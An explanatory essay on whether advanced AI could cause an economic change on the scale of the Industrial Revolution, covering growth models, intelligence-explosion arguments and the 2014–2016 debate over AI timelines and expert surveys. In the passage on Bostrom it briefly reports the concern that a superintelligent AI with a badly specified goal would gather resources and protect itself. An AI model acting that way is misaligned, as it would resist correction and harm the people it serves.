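# Advanced AI as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and why the case does not need it to be near

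## The two claims and the measures they use

Some researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy think that artificial intelligence (AI) could change human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, when Britain and then much of the world shifted from muscle, wood and water to machines and coal. The idea dates from the 1960s. Since then, economists have modelled such a change, forecasters have tried to estimate when it might happen, and charitable funders have spent money because of the idea.

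The case consists of two claims. The first, about scale, is that AI that exceeded human ability across the board could take over the work of invention, and so change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The second, about timing, is that such AI could plausibly arrive within a generation, or about twenty to thirty years, and that this is reason enough to take it seriously even if nobody expects it in the next few years.

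People often conflate the claims about scale and timing, but a sceptic can accept either and reject the other. Someone who thinks advanced AI is three centuries away may still agree that it would transform the economy when it came. Someone else may expect it by 2045 but doubt that it would change much, perhaps because the jobs that machines do badly would hold back everything that depends on them. Economic history and growth models provide evidence about the scale of the change, while computing trends and forecasters' judgement provide evidence about its timing.

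Both claims matter to the chance that an upheaval of this size begins within a generation. That chance equals the chance that the AI arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that the upheaval follows if it does. Someone who puts arrival at 30 percent, and upheaval after arrival at 50 percent, should put the combined chance at 15 percent. Whether 15 percent is high enough to act on is a matter of judgement, and better forecasts would not settle it.

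### Human-level, superintelligent, transformative, decisive

Human-level general AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is not general. Intellectual work includes science, engineering and the design of AI systems, so a human-level general AI could do an inventor's job. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The claim about scale refers to AI that exceeds human ability, which sounds like superintelligence, but several of the arguments for the claim need only human-level systems working in very large numbers.

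Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes the effect a system has, a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016, and its researcher Luke Muehlhauser later found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it described. His *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The term also does not require human-level ability, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that some AI systems could have effects of this kind without it.

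A decisive technology is one that sets the course of history, as farming and steam-powered industry did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this test because trying to abandon it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons meet it too, since they permanently changed the calculations of great powers, but they left most of economic life alone. Irreversibility is therefore not enough to make a technology decisive. Farming turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and industry began a rise in living standards that has continued ever since. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank both above electricity and the internal combustion engine, neither of which did as much on its own. The claim about scale is that AI belongs in the same class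 as farming and industry.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the argument over scale depends on rates of economic growth, and small differences in those rates lead to large differences in output over a few decades. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. It therefore doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At low rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

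| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 30 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 35 years | 1.8 |
| 3 percent | about 23 years | 2.4 |
| 10 percent | about 7 years | 17 |
| 30 percent | about 2.6 years | 2,600 |

Gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, has grown at around 3 percent a year in modern times. At that rate, the world economy doubles three times in seventy years. At 30 percent, the threshold for what some economists call explosive growth, it would grow almost fourteenfold in ten years.

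A doubling time holds only while the growth rate stays the same. World population growth peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963, according to the statistics publisher Our World in Data. At that rate the population doubles every 32 years, and two centuries of such growth would have produced more than 200 billion people. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to peak before 2100, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

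Growth in total output is also different from growth in output per person. If an economy grows by 2 percent while its population grows by 1.5 percent, output per person grows by only about half a percent.

### The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between about 1760 and 1830. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 personal project by Muehlhauser, charts six measures of human welfare and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, freedom from extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to wage war, and the share of people living in democracies. All six are nearly flat for millennia, then rise sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser found nothing else of remotely similar size in recorded history. Farming is the most likely rival, but it began before written records and the data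 are poor.

For output per person, Muehlhauser used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates, in 1990 dollars. They put the world average between 90 and 200 dollars a year from ancient times to 1800, then at 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000, a rise of more than thirtyfold in two centuries. That is probably an overstatement, because the starting point looks too low. Bare subsistence cost about 365 dollars a year in 1990 prices, as Broadberry (2022) notes in *British Economic Growth and Development*. Angus Maddison, a pioneer of long-run economic statistics, took 400 dollars as the least to expect of any society, since every society has some rich people.

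The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which continues Maddison's work, gives a more cautious figure. World output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, or nearly fourteenfold. That averages about 1.3 percent a year, a doubling every 53 years. The figure is uncertain, though no plausible correction would make so large a rise ordinary. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* warns that no official statistics fully cover any country's output before 1900, so the Maddison figures for earlier years rely on evidence such as wages and the size of towns.

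People also began to live longer. In 1800 no country had a life expectancy above 40 years, and the world average was below 30, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long*. The average was still only 32 in 1900 but reached 73 by 2023, according to later figures in Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Muehlhauser estimates that the average changed by perhaps five years in all the centuries before industrialization. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a complete cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

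World population grew from one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today. Each person now produces about fourteen times as much on average, so total world output has grown roughly a hundredfold. Catastrophes are much less visible on the same charts. The Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the people alive, by Muehlhauser's estimate, but the long-run trend in world population recovered.

Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industry caused all this, and says the assumption is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The doubt hardly matters for measuring the size of the change. It matters more for the claim about scale, which infers from the past that a technology can cause such a change. Heron built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. Historians still disagree about what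 those conditions were. As Broadberry recounts, Robert Allen stresses Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth building, while Joel Mokyr stresses a culture of experiment that brought scientists together with skilled craftsmen. Both explanations centre on new techniques, and the statistics partly support them. Between the 1690s and the 1830s British output per person grew by 0.34 percent a year, and greater use of labour, schooling, capital and land accounts for only 0.03 percentage points of that. The remaining 0.31 came from using those inputs more effectively. Economists commonly take this as a sign of better technology, but it is a residual, so it includes any errors in the other figures.

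Those growth rates are low. Broadberry reports that British output per person grew by 0.19 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, by 0.44 percent from the 1750s to the 1800s, and by 0.74 percent from the 1800s to the 1850s. At 0.44 percent, incomes take about 158 years to double. England's output per person had grown faster after the Black Death, at 0.76 percent a year, but only because the population was collapsing and the survivors had more land each. Nineteenth-century growth was new in that output per person rose while the population was also growing fast, by 1.34 percent a year. Almost two thirds of the growth in British output in those decades went into supporting more people.

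Steam took especially long to show its effects. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, yet steam contributed little to British growth before 1830, and its effect peaked about a century after the invention, once high-pressure engines had spread. Crafts (2004) dated these effects in *Steam as a general purpose technology* by estimating how much of each period's growth came from steam. His later review of the whole period, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), describes a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

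In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, an economist with perfect statistics would have seen incomes growing by less than half a percent a year and could easily have concluded that little was changing. Weak growth in the years after AI systems appear would therefore be poor evidence against their eventual importance. The same history is also a reason to expect any effect to come slowly, and people who think AI would work faster than steam have to explain why. They usually answer that AI, unlike steam engines, could help invent better versions of itself.

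### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a given kind of AI might arrive. Forecasters usually publish only one or two points from it. The 10 percent date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI will have arrived, and the median date is the year by which that chance reaches 50 percent. Neither is a prediction that the AI will arrive in that year. A forecaster may also put some probability on "never", and if that probability is above 50 percent, the timeline has no median.

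A forecast with a late median can still include a substantial chance that the AI arrives much earlier. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 both give a median of 2076. One is confident that the AI will come between 2066 and 2086, and so sees almost no chance of it by 2046. The other is very unsure and thinks it equally likely to arrive in any given year, if it has not arrived already. On the second view, with a median *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). This gives a 24 percent chance within twenty years if the median is fifty years away, and 13 percent if it is a century away.

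Assuming an equal chance in every year is a simplification that favors early arrival. If human-level general AI needs a series of discoveries, each building on the one before, the chance in the next few years is lower than the formula implies and the chance later on is higher. A late median is therefore compatible with a serious chance of early arrival, but establishing that chance requires separate evidence.

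The 10 percent date has the opposite weakness, because it tells us little about the median. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If that chance is exactly 10 percent and the annual chance stays constant, the median is around 2148. A forecaster who expected the odds to climb steeply after 2036 could give the same 10 percent and a median of 2050. And if 2036 passes without transformative AI, that won't refute the estimate, which allowed up to a 90 percent chance of that outcome.

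Any date must also refer to a specific event. Forecasts for superintelligence should be later than those for human-level general AI, and a system's arrival is a different event from the arrival of its effects. Open Philanthropy's estimate was for the development of the AI, and Muehlhauser adds that an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution need not have occurred by 2036. The gap between the steam engine and its greatest effect on growth was about a hundred years.

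## 1965 to 2000: Machines that design machines, and the economics of ideas

The idea that AI could help invent its own successors goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money, they could build one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

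Good had tightened the argument by the time of his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is close to what later writers call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good assumed that these machines would design still better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

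Good's argument is conditional, and it does not show that anyone can build the first machine. He separately guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978, "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts but does not weaken the conditional argument. He was more accurate about the method, since he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

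The weak step in the conditional argument is the one from better designers to an explosion. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every design takes the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the infinite series takes two years in total. If every design takes twice as much work as the last, each one takes a year and progress is steady. If every design takes three times as much work as the last, the designs take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and the eleventh takes nearly 58 years. Each machine is a better designer than the last in all three cases, but only the first case produces an explosion.

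Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not discuss how fast the work of designing better machines might get harder. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay came close to raising this issue. It suggested that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Decades later, Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, still treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

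### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Economists met the same question in studying ordinary growth, where the designers are human. Answering it requires some account of what an invention is and what it costs. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. Better instructions can make the same material more useful. A century earlier, the only visual use people had for iron oxide was as a pigment, but by 1990 they were putting it on plastic tape and recording films on it.

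Economists call instructions a nonrival good because one person's use of them does not limit anyone else's. A design, for example, costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy. Most goods are rival. Human skills are too, because a person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

Romer illustrated the consequence with a company that makes disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. If the company builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it can make twice as many drives without paying for the design again. If it also doubles the engineering time, to 20,000 hours, it might get a 30-megabyte drive. It would then have doubled all its inputs and tripled the storage it produces. Economists call this increasing returns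 to scale. The same holds for whole economies, because a larger population contains more potential inventors and everyone can use what each of them invents.

In Romer's model the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research, so doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. But in the decades after the early 1950s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose more than fivefold, while output per person grew no faster than before. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, judged the prediction inconsistent with the record of the industrialized countries and changed the model to fit it.

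The change concerns the idea production function, the equation that says how fast new technology appears. In its general form it is

new technology per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

where *L* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if contact and specialization make each of them more productive. The exponent φ describes the effect of what people already know. It is positive if past discoveries help with new ones, and negative if past researchers have already taken the easy ideas. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents equal 1.

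Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ*L*^λ / *A*^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, the bottom of that fraction gets bigger as technology improves, so a fixed research effort yields a smaller and smaller percentage gain. Growth is steady only if the top grows as fast as the bottom. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)*g*. Setting the two equal gives

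*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 1 percent more researchers every year, technology grows at 2 percent a year indefinitely. If the number of researchers then stops rising, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls to 1 percent over the next century and continues to fall after that.

Many economists disliked this result because it makes long-run growth depend on population growth. In *Growth*, a short review of the dispute, Jones (1998) explains that research subsidies would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others proposed models in which a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each kind stays the same and growth can continue without more people. Jones replied that this works only if φ equals exactly 1 and the variety of products grows in exact proportion to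 population. If variety grows more slowly than population, growth rates again rise without limit, and if it grows faster, long-run growth still depends on population growth. Choosing between the models required evidence, but economists began to measure directly whether ideas were getting harder to find only about two decades later.

If φ is below 1, the equation implies that a fixed amount of research by Good's machines would improve technology by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. An explosion would then require advances in technology to increase research effort. Something like that may already have happened over most of human history.

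### When more technology meant more inventors

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the idea production function with an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Under this assumption, until recently, better technology did not make people richer for long. It produced more food, and the population grew until income per person fell back to its old level. The larger population included more inventors, who improved technology further.

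The mathematics is simplest if population, and with it research effort, is proportional to technology. Replacing *L* with *A* in the idea production function then makes new technology per year proportional to *A*^(λ+φ), and the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ+φ−1). Growth therefore accelerates if λ + φ is above one, stays constant if it equals one, and slows if it is below one. With a sum of 1.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of *A*, so a fourfold rise in technology doubles the growth rate. The table shows how long each successive fourfold rise would take if growth started at 2 percent a year.

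| λ + φ | First fourfold rise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years |

The intervals in the bottom row add up to 100 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite level of technology. Nothing real can reach infinity, so some part of the equation must stop holding before then, but the formula can still be a good description until it does.

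Kremer's own model includes a fixed amount of land, which makes extra workers less productive. If labour earns two thirds of output, the population that a technology can feed rises with the cube of *A*, and growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than (1 − φ)/3, which is an easier condition to meet. From the long-run population record and modern growth rates, he estimated λ at about 1.2 and φ at about 0.4. These values are rough because they depend on treating the modern period as one of steady growth, but they satisfy even the stricter condition.

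In the model, if each person is equally likely to invent something, population should grow at a rate proportional to its size. Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years, the oldest of them from archaeology. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent a year from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then to 1600. Across the whole record, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and near zero when population was near zero. Three other sets of population estimates showed a similar pattern.

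This is good evidence that growth accelerated, but weaker evidence about the cause. Kremer acknowledged that an exponential function of the date, with a suitable constant, fits the growth rates well enough to make population redundant. He also considered a model in which existing technology speeds up further progress and population has no effect. To match the ancient data, that model needs a φ of about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so the model predicts that growth should have become eight times faster, but it did not.

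His other test relies less on ancient population estimates. Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, so technology could no longer spread among them. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced fastest and been the most densely populated by the time Columbus restored contact. Kremer compares the regions' densities in about 1500 with the predictions of his model, which he adjusted to match the Old World.

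| Region | Land (million sq km) | People per sq km, c. 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone needles, and had lost their ancestors' skill of making bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24.

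One chance in 24 is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size, including the quality of their land. The model also puts far too few people in the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in the long-run record. The ordering supports the idea that more people produce more technology, but it isn't enough to estimate how much more.

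The loop had broken by the late twentieth century, and Kremer's fuller model offers an explanation. Population takes time to respond to better technology. While inventions came slowly, births could keep up and income per person hardly rose. As the population grew, inventions came faster, until births could no longer keep up and people began to get richer. At low incomes, more income means more surviving children. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean they give up more income to raise them. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. Technology kept improving, but this no longer led to more inventors, and growth in output per person stopped accelerating.

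In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot showed how misleading such a formula can be when extended past that point. They fitted an accelerating curve to population data and projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumed was a joke.

### A series of faster modes

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up continuously. The economist Robin Hanson thought that long-run history looked more like long periods of growth at a constant rate, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted this pattern to estimates of gross world product over two million years. His preferred version has three modes. A hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years. A farming economy, dominant from about 4900 BCE, doubled every 909 years. An industrial economy doubles every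 6.3 years, though Hanson estimated that it was taking over so gradually that it would become dominant only in about 2020.

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. If the next jump were of similar size, the world economy would double about every one to two weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the slowest of Hanson's estimates on this version, it would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. Hanson called such suggestions fantastic, but added that an equally accurate forecast of the earlier jumps would have seemed just as fantastic to a hunter or a farmer.

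The extrapolation has very little evidence behind it, because there have been only two jumps between economic modes. It is also sensitive to the choice of formula. When Hanson added four exponential curves together, he got an industrial doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3, and a doubling time for the next mode of 0.05 to 4 years. His first announcement of the work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. The projected dates also varied. By one method the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and by others it would arrive between 2067 and 2120.

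Hanson tested the approach by fitting both formulas only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that gross world product would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually rose 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the takeover by industry forty years too late. That version now overestimates growth instead. Its formula implies about 5.5 percent a year when the industrial mode becomes dominant, but gross world product is still growing at around 3 percent.

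The early part of the record is also less independent of Kremer's evidence than it appears. Nobody has direct figures for prehistoric output, so Bradford DeLong, who compiled most of the series, inferred it from population estimates. The record still supports the modest conclusion that the steadiness of modern growth is weak evidence that nothing faster is possible, because the growth rate of the world economy has risen enormously at least twice, and people living before each rise had no reason to expect it. Hanson accepted that the economy might instead be near some fundamental limit.

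### Workers that an economy can build

Hanson's candidates for the next mode included an economy in which computers replace most human labour. Kremer's model gives a reason such an economy might accelerate. The old loop ended because richer people chose to have fewer children, and no such choice limits the number of machines. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a richer economy could build more computers and run more AI researchers on them, and their inventions would make the economy richer still. The number of AI workers could grow as population once did, but much faster, because a child takes at least twenty years to become a scientist.

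Romer distinguished designs, which are nonrival, from a person's skill, which is rival because it belongs to one body. An AI system's skill, however, is software, which he listed among the nonrival goods. Once someone has paid to develop it, copying it costs little, although every running copy needs its own computer. A better version can replace the old one on every machine at once. Research effort could therefore rise through both more machines and better software, whereas the population in Kremer's model could contribute only by growing.

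If AI research effort rises in proportion to technology, growth still accelerates only when the exponents λ and φ add up to more than one. Population history up to the 1960s cannot settle their values for AI, and researchers began to estimate them for AI development only in the 2020s. Growth does tend to accelerate sharply in economic models once machines can replace workers very effectively, because the economy can then produce more of every input that matters, as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains.

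That last requirement is demanding. In Kremer's model land was fixed, but growth still accelerated because inventions outpaced crowding. In an economy of AI workers, the fixed input would be any work that still needed people. If that included even a few essential steps in research, the supply of human researchers would still limit the pace of invention, however many machines the economy could build.

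## 2014 to 2016: The dispute over whether the case needs AI to be near

The claim that advanced AI deserves attention even if it is decades away became publicly disputed in the mid-2010s, after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom opened with Hanson's growth modes but put little weight on them, because he thought there were stronger reasons for concern. Like Good, he expected machines that match people in general intelligence to lead to machines that far surpass them, perhaps quickly. He worried that such a machine could pursue a goal its designers had specified badly, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. He argued that without great care, the result could be a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.

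Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with precision. He was wary of such predictions because forecasters had kept expecting human-level machines in about twenty years ever since the 1940s. He suggested that twenty years is attractive because it is near enough to get attention, far enough away for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first, and about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers. Even so, he thought that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew it had only a "moderately small probability" of happening.

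Many critics responded as if Bostrom had predicted that AI was near. In his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) complained of articles that tried to debunk the concern by listing the limits of existing AI. He argued that their writers had missed that making superintelligent AI safe might be hard enough to justify research decades ahead. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with these risks, had already explained this in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI to come later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted work to begin because they thought a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination. The blog Slate Star Codex noted in 2017 that people who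 expect AI soon are only modestly more likely to rate its risks as high.

### What the experts expected

Bostrom did use forecasts, but only to support what he called a weak conclusion. They came mainly from a survey that Müller and Bostrom later described in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined this as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". That is a looser standard than human-level general AI, because a machine could meet it and still fail at many professions. The table gives the median answers.

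| Group | Replies | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

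The overall median of 2040 largely reflects the views of people who attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence. They supplied 42 percent of the replies, and they attended because they wanted the field to pursue general AI. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", which makes the medians slightly earlier. Only 4 percent of respondents said the chance would never reach 50 percent, but 16.5 percent said it would never reach 90 percent.

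People who thought the question was confused were probably less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the people who hadn't replied held different views. They stressed that they wanted to gauge what experts thought, not to offer well-founded predictions.

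They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that it would within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Among the most cited authors, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

Bostrom thought the survey put too little probability on late dates. He considered a 10 percent chance that human-level machines would not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, too low. He concluded only that they had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later, so the topic was worth a closer look. Later surveys of AI researchers had much larger samples.

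### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom's surveys misrepresented the field. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. The fellows are researchers elected for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, eighty answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the results in an article arguing that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

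Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, pointed out in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad.

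Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought the chance of even human-level machines would not reach 50 percent for more than 25 years, so most of them would have given Etzioni the same answer as Russell. The figures support this, since someone who shared the median views of the most cited authors would see a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and expect superintelligence later still, well after Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041. They might still see a 10 or 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041, but a poll that asked for a single date could not record this.

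The two surveys differ more in how many respondents answered "never". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose it, compared with 4 percent in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey when the question was about a 50 percent chance. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a harder target than a machine that can do most jobs, and this may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that sceptics like Dreyfus had ignored Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

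Dafoe and Russell's main objection would hold even if every expert thought the danger was more than 25 years away. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison shows that distance alone is a poor reason for inaction, but it makes the case for AI risk look firmer than it was. Climate scientists in 2016 could measure the warming and explain its cause, but nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence. Muehlhauser had more modestly compared the case for AI risk to the climate science of 1975, when a few scientists had gathered an initial case but there was no consensus.

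They also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is far off, but little evidence of how often this happens. AI researchers had more often made the opposite mistake of expecting advances too soon, as Bostrom acknowledged.

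In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but still thought that claims about the risk should rest on data. He did not address the argument that a distant danger can need early work. In an interview with the magazine Inverse, he accepted that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years, but he did not think it was urgent.

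### The argument from lead time

The case that Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Dafoe and Russell were making can be set out as four premises:

1. Advanced AI would have very large effects.
2. The chance that it arrives within a few decades is not negligible.
3. Preparing for it would take a long time, longer than any clear warning is likely to allow.
4. Some of that preparation can usefully start now.

If all four are true, some work should start now, even if the most likely date for advanced AI is far away. The arguments from 2014 to 2016 were about a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

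Suppose preparation takes 15 years and an unmistakable warning comes 5 years before the AI arrives. Anyone who waits for the warning to start preparing will finish 10 years late, whether the AI is near or far off.

| AI arrives | Warning comes | Preparation ends, if it starts at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 2070 | 2065 | 2080 |
| 2120 | 2115 | 2130 |

These invented numbers show that waiting for the warning is a mistake, but not that anyone must start today. If people knew that the AI would arrive in 2120, they could start in 2105. Starting now makes sense because nobody knows the date. Suppose that the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median is fifty years away, and preparation takes 15 years. People who start now have a 19 percent chance that the AI arrives before they finish, and waiting ten years to start raises that to 29 percent. With a median a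 century away, the same delay raises it from 10 to 16 percent. Delay therefore adds risk even on a late timeline, though less, and whether avoiding that risk justifies an early start depends on the stakes.

If preparation takes 15 years, people could wait for a warning and still finish five years early, provided the warning came 20 years ahead instead of 5. Much of the dispute is about whether the warning period would be longer than the time needed to prepare, and nobody has measured either. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, in which case preparation would be faster.

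Brundage reports objections from two critics who doubted that the effects would be as large as Bostrom feared. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, suspected that AI might run into a wall of complexity that also limits human minds. Both objections weaken the case for a sudden takeover by one machine, but Hanson's does not count against a worldwide transformation, which he thought possible.

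### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that there was nothing useful to do yet. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was too far away for him to know how to work on it.

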